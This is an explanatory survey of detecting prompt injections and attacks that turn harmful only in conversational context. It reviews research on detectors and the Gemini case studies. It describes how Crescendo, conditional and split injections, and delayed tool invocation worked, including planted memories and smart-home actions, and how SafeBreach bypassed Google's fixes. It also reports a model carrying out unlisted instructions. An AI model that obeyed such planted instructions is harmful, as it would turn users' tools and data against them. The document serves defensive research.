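# Detecting prompt injections and adversarial suffixes that become harmful only in conversational context

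## How harmless-looking text becomes harmful in a conversation

Chatbots and AI agents run on large language models, programs that continue a text one small piece at a time. Companies that offer such systems often screen the traffic with a *detector*, a program that scores text or the model's internal states and flags likely parts of an attack. Screening message by message works best when the harmful part of an attack sits in one message. In some attacks, though, a reviewer could read each part alone and find nothing wrong, because the harm arises only when the model combines the newest message with an earlier question, a document the user opened or a note the assistant saved the week before.

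A *turn* is one user message and the model's answer to it. The *conversation history* is everything the model can see from before the current message: earlier turns, documents, stored memories, and tool results (what the model gets back when it searches the web or opens a file). *Context-dependent harm* is harm that results from a message combined with its history, when a reviewer would judge the message alone harmless.

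Suppose a user asks an office assistant to tidy up the notes from a private chat in which a colleague, Sam, mentions that he is looking for another job. Two turns later, the user writes, "Add that to the team newsletter." The request looks ordinary on its own, but it would reveal Sam's job search to the team. Nobody can tell this without going back two turns to see what "that" refers to.

### One stream of text

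A chat model receives the whole conversation as a single text, even though the chat window shows separate messages. Before each answer, software converts the list of messages, each with a role such as user or assistant, into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It adds control tokens that mark where each message begins and who sent it. The documentation of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Each new turn adds the previous answer and the next question to the sequence, so a sentence from the second turn is still part of the input at the ninth and can change what the model does there.

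The sequence a model reads contains much more than chat. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the dialogue history, retrieved content and the model's own reasoning. Role tags separate these parts, and developers intend the tags to set their authority. The operator's instructions are meant to outrank the user's, and the model may use information from a web page but is not meant to obey commands in it. Ye and colleagues measured which role a passage had taken on inside the model. They used probes, which are small classifiers that work on the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that represent the text it has read so far. A passage's style affected its internal role more than its tag did. When a command on a web page was phrased like a user's message, its internal representation resembled that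 of a user's message, and the stronger this confusion was, the more often the attack worked.

Models still resist many injections. They may do this by detecting that a passage came from a tool, which should work however the passage is worded, or by matching the passage to attacks from their training, which new wording can defeat. Ye and colleagues think current defenses rely mainly on matching, because human testers still reach success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

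In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field, for example, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, so that the database never interprets a visitor's input as a command. A language model makes no such separation, because it only predicts the next token. David C counts detectors among the attempts to add a distinction between data and instructions. He expects such measures to reduce the risk, but warns against products marketed as eliminating it.

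### Injections, jailbreaks and suffixes

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) explains that when an application joins its own prompt *p* and some outside data *d* into one string, the model may follow instructions in *d* and neglect *p*. The injection is *indirect* when it arrives in a document, web page or tool result. David C gives the example of a job applicant who never uses the recruiter's software but hides a line in a CV so that the software approves it.

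A *jailbreak* is an attempt by the user to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Some detectors do not distinguish jailbreaks from injections, which Jacob and colleagues list as a likely cause of false alarms. A user can jailbreak a model without overriding any application's prompt, and an injection need not break any safety rule. For example, forwarding an invoice is permitted, and becomes an attack only because the user did not ask for it.

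An *adversarial suffix* is a string, usually found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a prompt to change the model's behavior. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) reports that the search mostly requires access to the model's internals. The string typically contains no request of its own and affects the model only in combination with the request before it.

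Whether a sentence is an injection can depend on the conversation. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) give the example of a document with a line asking the reader to send the completed report to a given address. That line is content to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A detector that reads only the document receives the same input in both cases, so it must misclassify one of them. Chang and colleagues therefore classify every injection together with the user's task and the system that receives it.

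### Three patterns

A series of harmless-looking messages can gradually lead a conversation to harm. In *Crescendo*, an attack that Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2024, a user starts with innocuous questions and moves to a harmful one in small steps, each building on the model's last response. Microsoft explained in an April 2024 blog post that its filters could not at first detect the intent because no single prompt was a threat. Each request also went only slightly beyond the model's previous answer, which gave the model little to react to. The attacker here is the user, and the user's messages do contain the intent, though it is spread thinly across them.

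An attacker can also plant an instruction early in a conversation that takes effect later. Chang and colleagues call an injection conditional if it applies only once a specified event happens, such as the user moving from asking about an invoice to paying it. A defense that tests the document on a dummy task will find nothing unusual if that task doesn't meet the condition. The attacker writes the document, and the user, who is the victim, unknowingly supplies the trigger. This happened with Google's Gemini, where a user's later reply set off instructions planted in a document.

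An attack can also arrive in pieces. Chang and colleagues describe a case in which a coding agent, Devin, came across two prepared web pages during its research. Each page contained half of the instructions for a data leak, and the files became public only because the agent followed both. They call such injections multi-payload and warn that defenses that inspect each input separately may miss them. In this case, an outside attacker relies on the agent to combine the pieces. A user can also split an attack, by asking for innocuous components in separate exchanges and combining the answers outside the chat. If those exchanges are separate conversations, even a detector that reads all of one conversation gets only part of the attack.

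A detector should look for different things depending on who the attacker is. Microsoft distinguishes malicious prompts, where the user is the attacker, from poisoned content, which a third party writes and a well-intentioned user gives to the model. A program that tracks the user's intent through a conversation can find signs of a Crescendo attack. It may find nothing in an indirect injection, because the user only wanted a summary and was satisfied with the one they got.

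Jacob and colleagues use the same observation for a different purpose. They argue that because users are unlikely to attack themselves, an injection detector can treat plain chat as harmless and should above all avoid false alarms on it. This is sensible for a question typed into an empty chat window, but less so once the assistant opens web pages and files mid-conversation. They studied neither longer conversations nor tool use.

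Published tests include few delayed or fragmented attacks. Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine injection benchmarks and found that most were visible, unconditional and in one piece. Conditional and multi-payload attacks appeared mainly in benchmarks built to test them. To see what the other benchmarks might miss, they took 40 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, none of which had succeeded against a recent OpenAI model. They had another model rewrite the cases so that each attack was conditional, stayed on the user's topic and altered only the content of an action or answer. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded. Because the rewriting changed three properties at once, the experiment cannot show how much the condition contributed, but it does show that resisting all the original attacks did not mean the model could resist variants of them.

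### What a detector reads

A *stateless* detector scores each turn separately, so for the newsletter request it scores only six ordinary words. An operator can instead give the detector the whole history with every new message, or use a *stateful* detector, which carries information from turn to turn. With either approach, the detector may be able to connect "that" with Sam's plans.

Microsoft passed the prior conversation to its existing detectors, without improving the detectors themselves, and reports that this significantly weakened Crescendo attacks. It gives no figures for the attacks caught or the harmless conversations flagged. False alarms matter here because a long history contains more text that can look suspicious.

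Operators also have to choose whether to wait for the model's answer before judging a conversation. A *prompt-only* detector runs before the model answers. A *response-aware* detector also reads the answer, so in the newsletter case it would see a draft with Sam's name in it. Crescendo relies on the model's own replies for much of its effect, which is why Russinovich and colleagues say it bypasses defenses that react mainly to the user's prompts. Microsoft added a separate detection system that covers both the prompts and the generated content. However, a response-aware detector can't check an answer until the model has produced at least part of it, and if the model is an agent with tools, the check has to come before the action.

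### Catches and false alarms

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold the operator picks. The *catch rate*, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless conversations that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Harmless traffic so outweighs attacks that a detector is fit for use only if its false positive rate is extremely low, which Jacob and colleagues call the base-rate problem. For example, if 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate will raise 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. A moderator who reviews them will find that only about 8% are attacks.

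They trained a detector of their own, also called PromptShield, on top of a Llama model with eight billion parameters, and reported its catch rate at four settings. If those rates held for the same 1,000,000 conversations, the counts would be:

| False positive rate | Attacks caught (of 1,000) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 948 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 878 | 4,995 | 15% |
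| 0.1% | 653 | 999 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 475 | about 500 | 49% |

At the strictest setting, nearly half of the alarms are correct, and more than half of the attacks go undetected. These rates also somewhat overstate performance. Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds on the same data they tested on, which they say they should not have done, and the data consist of single prompts.

*ROC-AUC* summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the catch rate against the false positive rate, and it equals the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. However, most of the curve covers false positive rates no operator would accept. Among the earlier detectors that Jacob and colleagues tested, Meta's PromptGuard had the highest ROC-AUC, 0.874, and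 caught 12.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. InjecGuard had a lower ROC-AUC, 0.765, but caught 20.4% at the same false positive rate. Meta had reported a catch rate of 71% for PromptGuard at that rate on other data, so although the catch rate at a fixed false positive rate is more useful than ROC-AUC, it does not carry over reliably from one test set to another.

*F1* combines the catch rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

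F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and depends heavily on the mix of attacks and harmless examples in the test. The detector from the worked example has an F1 of 0.15, but it would score 0.94 on a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless conversations. Comparing F1 scores from tests with different mixes is therefore close to meaningless.

A detector's false alarm rate also depends on which harmless examples researchers use to test it. A *hard negative* is a harmless example chosen because it resembles an attack, such as a pharmacist's question about overdoses. A detector that does well on small talk may flag many hard negatives. To measure false alarms in ordinary use, researchers can test on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal, does not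 directly measure detection, because an attempt can fail when the model refuses, even if no detector is involved.

### Remarks that offend only in context

The idea of judging a message by the conversation before it is older than today's chatbots. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) studied remarks that offend only in context. In one of its dialogues, someone says they cook on occasion but like reading more, and the other person replies that reading the menu doesn't count. The reply is an insult in that exchange but would hardly seem offensive elsewhere.

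Researchers took a classifier that did well on abusive comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with an F1 of 83.4 out of 100, and asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would pass as safe. The workers scored 4.56 out of 5 on average. After two rounds of retraining on such messages, the average fell to 1.6. The researchers then retrained the classifier once more and gave the workers a piece of dialogue to reply to, and the average rose to 2.89. With earlier messages to refer to, the workers could often imply something offensive without saying it.

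Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 such replies, mixed them with nine times as many safe ones, and trained classifiers with and without the preceding dialogue. Adding the dialogue raised the F1 of BERT, a language network that can relate words to one another across a text, from 56.8 to 60.5. F1 rose from 59.0 to 66.4 for a version with dialogue segments, an extra input that marks which words belong to the last remark and which to the history. For fastText, a much simpler classifier, F1 fell from 37.1 to 23.6. FastText averages the vectors of all its input words, which the researchers think is probably too crude a method to make use of context. Several lines of pleasant small talk presumably outweigh the one nasty remark in the average.

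A longer input helps only a classifier that can relate the last remark to the earlier ones, and even the best one tested was well short of reliable. The workers had also written their replies to fool classifiers that read one remark at a time, and nobody then tried to fool the classifiers that read the dialogue.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) examined the hidden states of three open language models, each with roughly seven to nine billion parameters, during attacks spread over individually benign turns. The hidden states for harmful and harmless conversations separated best when the model had the full history. They generally separated less well when it had only the latest message, or the whole conversation combined into a single message, so the boundaries between turns seem to carry information, as they did for BERT. Separation was also weaker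 in the early turns of an attack than in the later ones, which could make it harder to stop an attack early.

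## Google Gemini: instructions planted in a document and triggered by a later reply

Google's assistant Gemini can use tools to search a user's email and files, look up flights or switch on the lights at home, with the user's permissions. An attacker with no access to those files can still send the user an email, and if Gemini follows instructions in that email, it uses the user's access on the attacker's behalf. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem.

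Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, looked for this weakness in November 2023, when Google still called the product Bard. Embrace the Red's *Google Gemini* reported in 2024 that injected instructions could get the assistant to call four tools at once, including those for flights and hotels, but the Workspace extension, which reads the user's email and documents, did not run. Rehberger inferred that Google had barred Gemini from calling certain sensitive tools in the same turn that it takes in untrusted content.

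Such a rule does not depend on recognizing the attack, so rewording the attack does not defeat it. But the rule lapses when the turn ends, while the email stays in the conversation history.

Rehberger therefore wrote an email containing an instruction for Gemini to follow later. When the user asked Gemini to retrieve the email, the instruction only became part of the conversation. When the user made their next request, Gemini searched their files and copied a document into the chat without being asked to. Rehberger calls this *delayed tool invocation*. It is a conditional injection that makes the assistant use a tool.

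The damage was limited at the time because the document appeared only in the user's own chat. Google had already fixed a flaw that would have let an attacker extract it through images that the chat window loads from an outside server. Rehberger warned that the impact would be high if someone found another way to extract data, or if Google gave Gemini tools that could write as well as read. Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue.

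### False memories

Google then gave Gemini a tool that saves facts about paying subscribers to a long-term memory for use in later conversations. The same-turn rule appeared to cover this tool too. In February 2025, Embrace the Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* showed that the old technique still bypassed the rule.

In the demonstration, a user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks Gemini for a summary. The document contains hidden instructions for writing that summary. Gemini's summary is normal except for an added condition that Gemini should save certain facts about the user if the user gives a certain kind of short reply. The summary ends with a friendly offer to continue. When the user accepts, Gemini calls the memory tool and saves the attacker's facts, apparently treating the reply as the user's own request to do so. Rehberger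 then asks Gemini for his age to confirm that the false entry was saved.

A false memory carries over into other conversations, whereas the planted instruction in the 2024 version belonged to a single chat. The document is not in the history of those other conversations, so a detector that reads the whole conversation will not find it. The user may notice the attack, because the condition is visible in the summary and Gemini shows a clear notice, with a link to the saved information, whenever it uses the memory tool. Rehberger compares the attack to phishing because it depends on the user continuing the conversation, though he thinks that is probably not hard to arrange.

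### Two turns that each pass inspection

A stateless detector has little to flag in either turn. In the first, the user asks for a summary of a document, and Gemini reads it and writes the summary without calling a forbidden tool. In the second, the user sends a short, friendly reply and Gemini saves a memory. No untrusted content arrives in that turn, so the same-turn rule does not apply.

A program that examines the two turns together still can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate request if it records only which tools ran and in what order. Suppose a user uploads a collection of recipes, asks for a summary and adds, "If I say yes afterwards, remember that I'm a vegetarian." They read the summary and say yes. Gemini has read a document, received a short reply and saved a memory, as in the attack. But here the user wrote the condition, whereas in the attack someone else planted it in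 the document.

A system that uses an instruction's origin to detect this attack would have to track that origin for as long as the text stayed in the history, including when the model copied the instruction. In Rehberger's demonstration, Gemini's summary repeated the condition from the document, so by the second turn it was part of an assistant message. A program that relied on role tags alone would probably label it as Gemini's text. Some detectors recover part of the missing information by comparing an embedded instruction with the user's request, and another, DART, traces a shift in the model's internal state to one piece of context.

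A detector that examines the text itself could have flagged the attack in the first turn, because the condition appeared in plain words in both the document and the summary. But it would have had to do so before anything had happened, based on an event that might never occur. Harmless documents often contain conditional instructions too. A recipe may include steps to follow if the sauce splits, and an office manual may list whom to call if the alarm goes off.

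Embrace the Red recommends a simpler measure in which Gemini asks the user to confirm every sensitive tool call once untrusted data has entered the conversation. This extends the same-turn rule to the rest of the conversation, and it would have stopped the attack if the user read the confirmation request. However, Gemini would have to ask often, because an assistant that reads people's email has untrusted data in a large share of its conversations. Users who confirm something ten times a day may stop reading the requests.

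MITRE, a US nonprofit organization, has since added the technique to ATLAS, its catalog of attacks on AI systems, as AML.T0094. The entry, *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions*, defines it as including instructions for an AI system to follow in response to a future event, such as a keyword or the next interaction. According to the entry, attackers may use the technique to evade detection or bypass controls, such as a block that applies for only one turn.

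### How serious is it?

Rehberger reported the memory problem to Google in December 2024, more than a year after he reported the underlying technique. By his account, Google rated it an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact, but left open whether the product team would fix it. He replied that the impact on an individual user could still be significant, because false information in memory can influence later answers and decisions.

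Public records suggest the case was a demonstration. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory*, a machine-written entry in an AI incident monitor, classes it as a hazard because researchers had shown it only under controlled conditions. PromptRiskDB's *Planting Instructions for Delayed Automatic AI Agent Tool Invocation*, a summary of the 2024 version, labels it an exercise.

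In the same month that Rehberger published the memory attack, Nassi, Cohen and Yair reported a much longer list of attacks to Google. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. Many began with a calendar invitation whose title contained the injection. The attacker needed the victim's email address and, depending on the victim's calendar settings, might also need to be a known contact. The victim only had to ask Gemini about upcoming events.

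The delayed trigger also helped the attack get around the separation between Gemini's agents. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns tasks to specialized agents for the calendar, email or home devices. Only the orchestrator may start an agent, and each agent keeps its working context to itself. Google intended this to stop a compromised calendar agent from reaching the agent that controls home devices. But the calendar agent returned its output to the orchestrator, including an instruction hidden in an event title. When the user then thanked Gemini for reading out the events, the orchestrator started the home agent, which opened the windows or turned on the boiler. In other scenarios, Gemini deleted a calendar event or joined a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. The researchers ran all of these attacks on their own accounts.

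They also scored the risks, with a method adapted from car security. Likelihood is the average of six factors, each rated from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. Most of the attacks got the same ratings:

| Factor | What the attack needs | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | a laptop | 3 |
| Expertise | roughly a bachelor's degree in computing | 2 |
| Opportunity | any time | 3 |
| Prior knowledge | the victim's email address | 2 |
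| Preparation | less than a day | 3 |
| User's part | a frequent request, such as reading out events | 2 |

The average is 15/6 = 2.5, and 2.4 or higher counts as very likely. Impact is the worst of the financial, operational, safety and privacy consequences. By this method, 73% of the threats were high to critical.

Nassi and colleagues' "very likely" rating may not contradict Google's "low likelihood", because their score measures how easy an attack is, not how many people are trying it. Their impact rating is fairly close to Google's for attacks on memory. They rate disinformation planted in Gemini's memory as minor, which combines with "very likely" to give a medium risk. They rate opening someone's windows as critical, because a stranger could then photograph the person at home. Both attacks use much the same technique, so a severity rating for delayed tool invocation soon goes out of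 date if Google keeps connecting Gemini to new tools.

### Google's defenses

Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. In June 2025 it described its protections in Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Besides training Gemini 2.5 on attacks, the company listed five layers around the model:

- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files. If they find some in one of several items, Gemini leaves that item out, and if all the items contain them, it blocks the response.
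- Added instructions around the content remind the model to do the user's task and ignore commands in the content.
- Filters remove suspicious links and prevent external images from loading.
- Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
- Notices tell users when one of the defenses has stopped something.

A classifier can stop a delayed instruction in the first turn by removing the planted text before it enters the conversation. If the classifier fails, a confirmation request can still stop the action in the second turn, whatever the source of the instruction. In its full statement, which Nassi, Cohen and Yair published on their project's website, Google says that confirmations now cover risky operations on Workspace data, across applications and on devices. Google also says that it reran the original prompts along with many variations and confirmed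 that the defenses held. It gives no catch rates or false alarm rates, and it calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them on the live product. Nassi and colleagues estimated that the risk remaining after mitigations was very low to medium.

Rerunning known prompts is a weaker test than letting an attacker adapt, as Google found in 2025. Its researchers tested several defenses on Gemini, first against injections written without regard to any defense, then against automated attackers that kept revising their injections to beat the defense in use. Defenses that did well in the first test, such as marking off untrusted text or having the model check its own answer, were much less effective in the second. The researchers also fine-tuned Gemini on such attacks, ran the adaptive test on Gemini 2.5, and tried combining the training with other defenses. Google reports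 that the training significantly improved the model's resistance, but still says the goal of the whole system is to make attacks more difficult and expensive.

*Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports new tests by SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, this time mainly of Gemini's voice assistant. The known form of delayed tool invocation now failed in every attempt. Through trial and error, the company's researcher concluded that a new check used both the user's last message and Gemini's last output to determine whether a bare "yes" made sense as permission for a powerful tool. If so, Google had replaced a rule about one turn with a check on how two messages fit together, which is a small step toward a stateful detector.

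SafeBreach bypassed this check too. Its new attacks reproduced most of the earlier outcomes and also planted false memories, which its delayed attacks had not done before. SafeBreach reported the problem on August 17, 2025, and Google confirmed on November 14 that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. The second fix, like part of the first, therefore depends on a classifier recognizing malicious text, and new wording may get past it.

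Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google now collects new attacks from its own testers, automated searches, outside researchers and public reports, and generates variants of them to retrain its classifiers. It keeps confirmation rules, link filters and limits on which tools Gemini may chain together in a central policy engine, where staff can change them faster than they can retrain a model. To measure a defense, Google simulates attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with the defense on and then off. Gavish reports that attack success has fallen without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but publishes no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many delayed instructions still get through or how often the classifiers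 remove a harmless email.

An attacker may not need to plant anything in the earlier turns. Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *ContextLure* that an attacker who can read a harmless conversation can use its details to make a later injection more persuasive, which raised attack success on AgentDojo from 20.3% to 33.8%.

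## Detectors that compare an embedded instruction with the user's request

A detector needs the user's request to judge an embedded instruction. Suppose a user gives an assistant an electricity bill that contains the sentence "Transfer the amount to this account." The assistant can follow that instruction if the user asked it to pay the bill. But if the user only asked for a summary, the assistant should report the payment details, and a transfer would be suspicious.

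*AlignSentinel* (2026) reports that earlier detectors typically treat any instruction in outside content as malicious, so they would flag the bill both times. It proposes three classes instead: instructions that support the user's task, instructions that conflict with it, and text without instructions. Other researchers have found different ways to use the user's request in detection.

### Scoring each sentence against the request

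*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents a detector called CAD (context-aware detection). It receives the user's request and a document that a tool has returned in response. CAD estimates how likely each sentence in the document is to be malicious, deletes those that score above 0.5 and passes the rest to the agent. A false alarm therefore doesn't stop the task, but it may delete something the agent needs.

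CAD relies on an embedding model, a program that converts text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a request *q*, a document *s* and one of its sentences *s*ⱼ, CAD computes two lists of 1,024 numbers:

- φ(*s*ⱼ), the embedding of the sentence alone
- φ(*q* + *s*) − φ(*q* + *s* without *s*ⱼ), the change in the embedding of the request and document together when the sentence is added

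The second list is meant to show how predictable the sentence is given the surrounding text. A small neural network takes both lists and outputs the probability that the sentence is malicious. Liu and colleagues trained only this network and left the embedding model unchanged.

For the bill, the first list is the same whether the user wants a payment or a summary, but the second differs because the request is part of both embeddings. Whether this difference changes the verdict depends on what the network learned in training.

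A language model wrote the documents, user requests and attack goals for the training data, guided by a few examples from the banking, Slack and travel tasks in AgentDojo. Liu and colleagues inserted the malicious instructions at random points between sentences, then paired each version of a document with every request written for that document, producing 24,665 labeled examples. They labeled inserted sentences malicious and original sentences harmless, whatever the request. The data therefore contained no sentence that was harmless under one request and malicious under another, which is the distinction needed for the bill. The network could still learn that planted instructions tend to fit no request well.

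### How much the request helped

Liu and colleagues tested CAD on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life that involve tools and attack goals absent from the training data. They report the agent's completed tasks and attack success rates with CAD in place, rather than CAD's catch rate and false positive rate. Completed tasks indirectly measure false alarms, because when there is no attack, every sentence CAD deletes is harmless, and an agent that loses too many of them will fail.

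On AgentDojo, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, fixed attacks succeeded 59.6% of the time without a defense and never with CAD. In the adaptive attacks, another model rewrote the injections over six rounds using feedback from the defended agent. These attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with CAD and 52.5% without a defense. PIGuard, a detector that doesn't take the user's request as input, also stopped all the fixed attacks, but 26.7% of the adaptive ones succeeded against it.

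With no attack present, CAD reduced the share of completed AgentDojo tasks from 65.8% to 57.6%. In the banking tasks, which include paying a bill, the share stayed at 56.2%. CAD therefore doesn't seem to have interfered much with ordinary payments, though its training data were modeled on the same set of tasks.

Liu and colleagues also trained one version of CAD without the user's request and another without the rest of the document. On AgentDojo the three versions differed by at most 6.6 percentage points on any measure. The differences were larger on AgentDyn:

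| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 46.7% | 50.0% | 35.1% | 30.3% |
| Full CAD | 36.7% | 3.5% | 8.6% | 18.5% |
| CAD without the request | 28.3% | 7.9% | 7.5% | 12.9% |
| CAD without the rest of the document | 16.7% | 2.8% | 4.9% | 11.1% |

When CAD ran without the user's request, the agent completed fewer tasks and fixed attacks succeeded about twice as often. When CAD ran without the rest of the document, fewer attacks succeeded, but Liu and colleagues attribute this to CAD deleting so much that the agent could no longer do its work.

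The evidence for including the request is weaker than it looks in the table. The figures for full CAD and for CAD without the request correspond to 22 and 17 completed tasks out of 60. When Liu and colleagues raised full CAD's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 in another experiment, the agent completed only 14 tasks, even though CAD should have deleted fewer sentences and the agent should have done at least as well. Since that change lowered the count by eight, a difference of five could easily be chance. Including the rest of the document made a difference of 12 tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

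To make CAD more robust to rewording, Liu and colleagues trained it further on altered attacks. They minimized

*L* = α × *L*(altered attacks) + (1 − α) × *L*(original examples),

where *L* measures the network's errors and α sets the weight of the altered attacks. They tried altering the embeddings directly, and also had a language model rewrite the malicious sentences in seven styles. One style was a conditional instruction, the form that the delayed attack on Gemini used. With α = 0.05 and the rewritten sentences, no adaptive attack succeeded on AgentDojo and the agent still completed 41.7% of tasks. On AgentDyn the same setting left it completing 3.3%. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing α separately for each application, which an operator can do only with test data that resemble its own traffic.

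### Comparing short descriptions of tasks

Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) observe in *PromptSleuth* that an attacker can reword an injection endlessly but still has to add an unauthorized task. Their detector uses a language model to summarize the operator's instructions and the incoming prompt as tasks of two to five words each, such as "manage calendar" or "send email". The model then labels each incoming task as related or unrelated to the operator's task, and the detector raises an alarm if any are unrelated.

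PromptSleuth compares prompts with the operator's instructions because it treats the user as the possible attacker. To apply it to the bill, one would replace the operator's instructions with the user's request. "Transfer money" is related to "pay bill" but not to "summarize document", so the detector should be able to distinguish the two cases.

PromptSleuth's performance depends heavily on the model that writes the summaries. On Wang, Zhang and Gu's own benchmark, it missed fewer than 0.1% of attacks with either GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5-mini. With GPT-4.1-mini, however, it flagged 14.5% of harmless prompts, because the model sometimes misclassified task-like passages in the data as tasks. GPT-5-mini reduced the false positive rate to 0.08% but raised the average time per check from 1.8 to 13.6 seconds.

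On AgentDojo, the version with GPT-5-mini missed 3.4% of attacks and flagged 2.4% of harmless prompts. These are good results for a detector not trained on the benchmark. But if one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only about 4% of the alarms would be correct.

### Rules about what the agent is doing

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the agent's next action, such as a payment, and first looks for the text that led to it. It uses a language model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each part of its input as it processes the action. It finds the short stretches with the highest average weight and keeps some text around them, by default three excerpts of about 210 tokens each. The second step therefore doesn't have to process everything the agent has retrieved.

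In that second step, another model reads the excerpts together with the user's task, the agent's action and a list of written rules. It gives a brief reason for its verdict and quotes any injection it finds. One rule is that an instruction isn't an injection if it leads to an action the task requires. This rule exempts the transfer if the user asked for the bill to be paid, but not if the user asked for a summary. In a similar example from Wang, Zou and colleagues, a user wants an electricity bill paid, and the monitor flags a planted request for a separate payment to someone else.

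Another rule exempts content from a source that the user named. If the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, instructions in Alice's email don't count as injections. This should prevent many false alarms. Taken literally, though, the rule would also exempt the bill whenever the user mentions it, even if they only want a summary, and the document in the Gemini attack, which the user had uploaded and asked about. The monitor weighs the rules together instead of applying each one strictly, so it might still catch such cases, but this rule makes that less likely.

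AgentWatcher reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of completed tasks fell from 73% to 71%. It also remained fairly effective against attackers who adapted to it. On a code completion dataset, two automated methods that optimized attacks against both the agent's model and the monitor succeeded 6% and 8% of the time, compared with 55% and 60% without a defense.

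On AgentDyn, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 48.3% of tasks. This is better than CAD's result, but the agent used GPT-4o, a stronger model than the GPT-4o-mini in CAD's main test. Wang, Zou and colleagues also added a rule just for AgentDyn that sensitive details such as account numbers aren't injections by themselves. An operator could write similar rules for its own application, but would have to find out which ones it needs.

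Each check took about eight seconds. They therefore suggest running AgentWatcher only before risky actions, such as executing a shell command or accessing credentials.

### Asking which instructions the model means to follow

Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, argue that a planted instruction matters only if the model is going to follow it. Many emails contain instructions, such as a professor's directions for submitting homework, that an assistant will read and ignore. A detector that flags everything phrased as an instruction flags these emails needlessly.

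IntentGuard works with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It inserts text at the start of the reasoning that prompts the model to list the instructions it will follow, and it prompts the model to revise the list at the end. An example in the prompt shows the model how to add an instruction that it decides to follow partway through its reasoning. IntentGuard then searches the input for the wording of each listed instruction to find where it came from. If an instruction came from untrusted text, such as a tool result, IntentGuard either asks the user to confirm it or masks the passage and runs the model again.

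IntentGuard thus checks where an instruction came from, not whether it fits the user's task. If the user wants a summary of the bill, the model should list only that request, and IntentGuard raises no alarm. If the user wants the bill paid, the model may also list the sentence about the transfer, and IntentGuard will then wrongly flag a payment that the user asked for.

Kang and colleagues found no false alarms in ordinary runs of AgentDojo's 97 tasks or of Mind2Web, a benchmark for agents that use websites. The choice of tests may partly explain this result, because PromptArmor, a simpler detector, also had none on these benchmarks. In a different setup, Wang, Zhang and Gu measured a 3.6% false positive rate for PromptArmor on AgentDojo.

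IntentGuard also reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on one model, Qwen3-32B, from 72.3% to 9.2% on AgentDojo and from 100% to 8.5% on Mind2Web. The attackers could see the model's reasoning and tried to keep the planted instruction off the list.

Kang and colleagues compared the instructions the model listed with those it carried out under adaptive attack on AgentDojo. The model listed and carried out 19.3% of all instructions, and carried out another 10.9% without listing them. The lists therefore missed more than a third of the instructions it carried out. These figures include the user's own instructions, so they don't show how many of the missed ones were malicious, but they do show that a model's stated plans are an unreliable guide to what it will do.

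### Attacks that fit the request

CAD, PromptSleuth and AgentWatcher all depend to some degree on the idea that a malicious instruction departs from the user's task. The definition of an injection in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) includes an attack task *t*ₐdᵥ that differs from the trusted user task *t*ᵤ. Nearly every attack meets this condition if the tasks are described in enough detail, but a detector may use a less detailed description that omits the difference.

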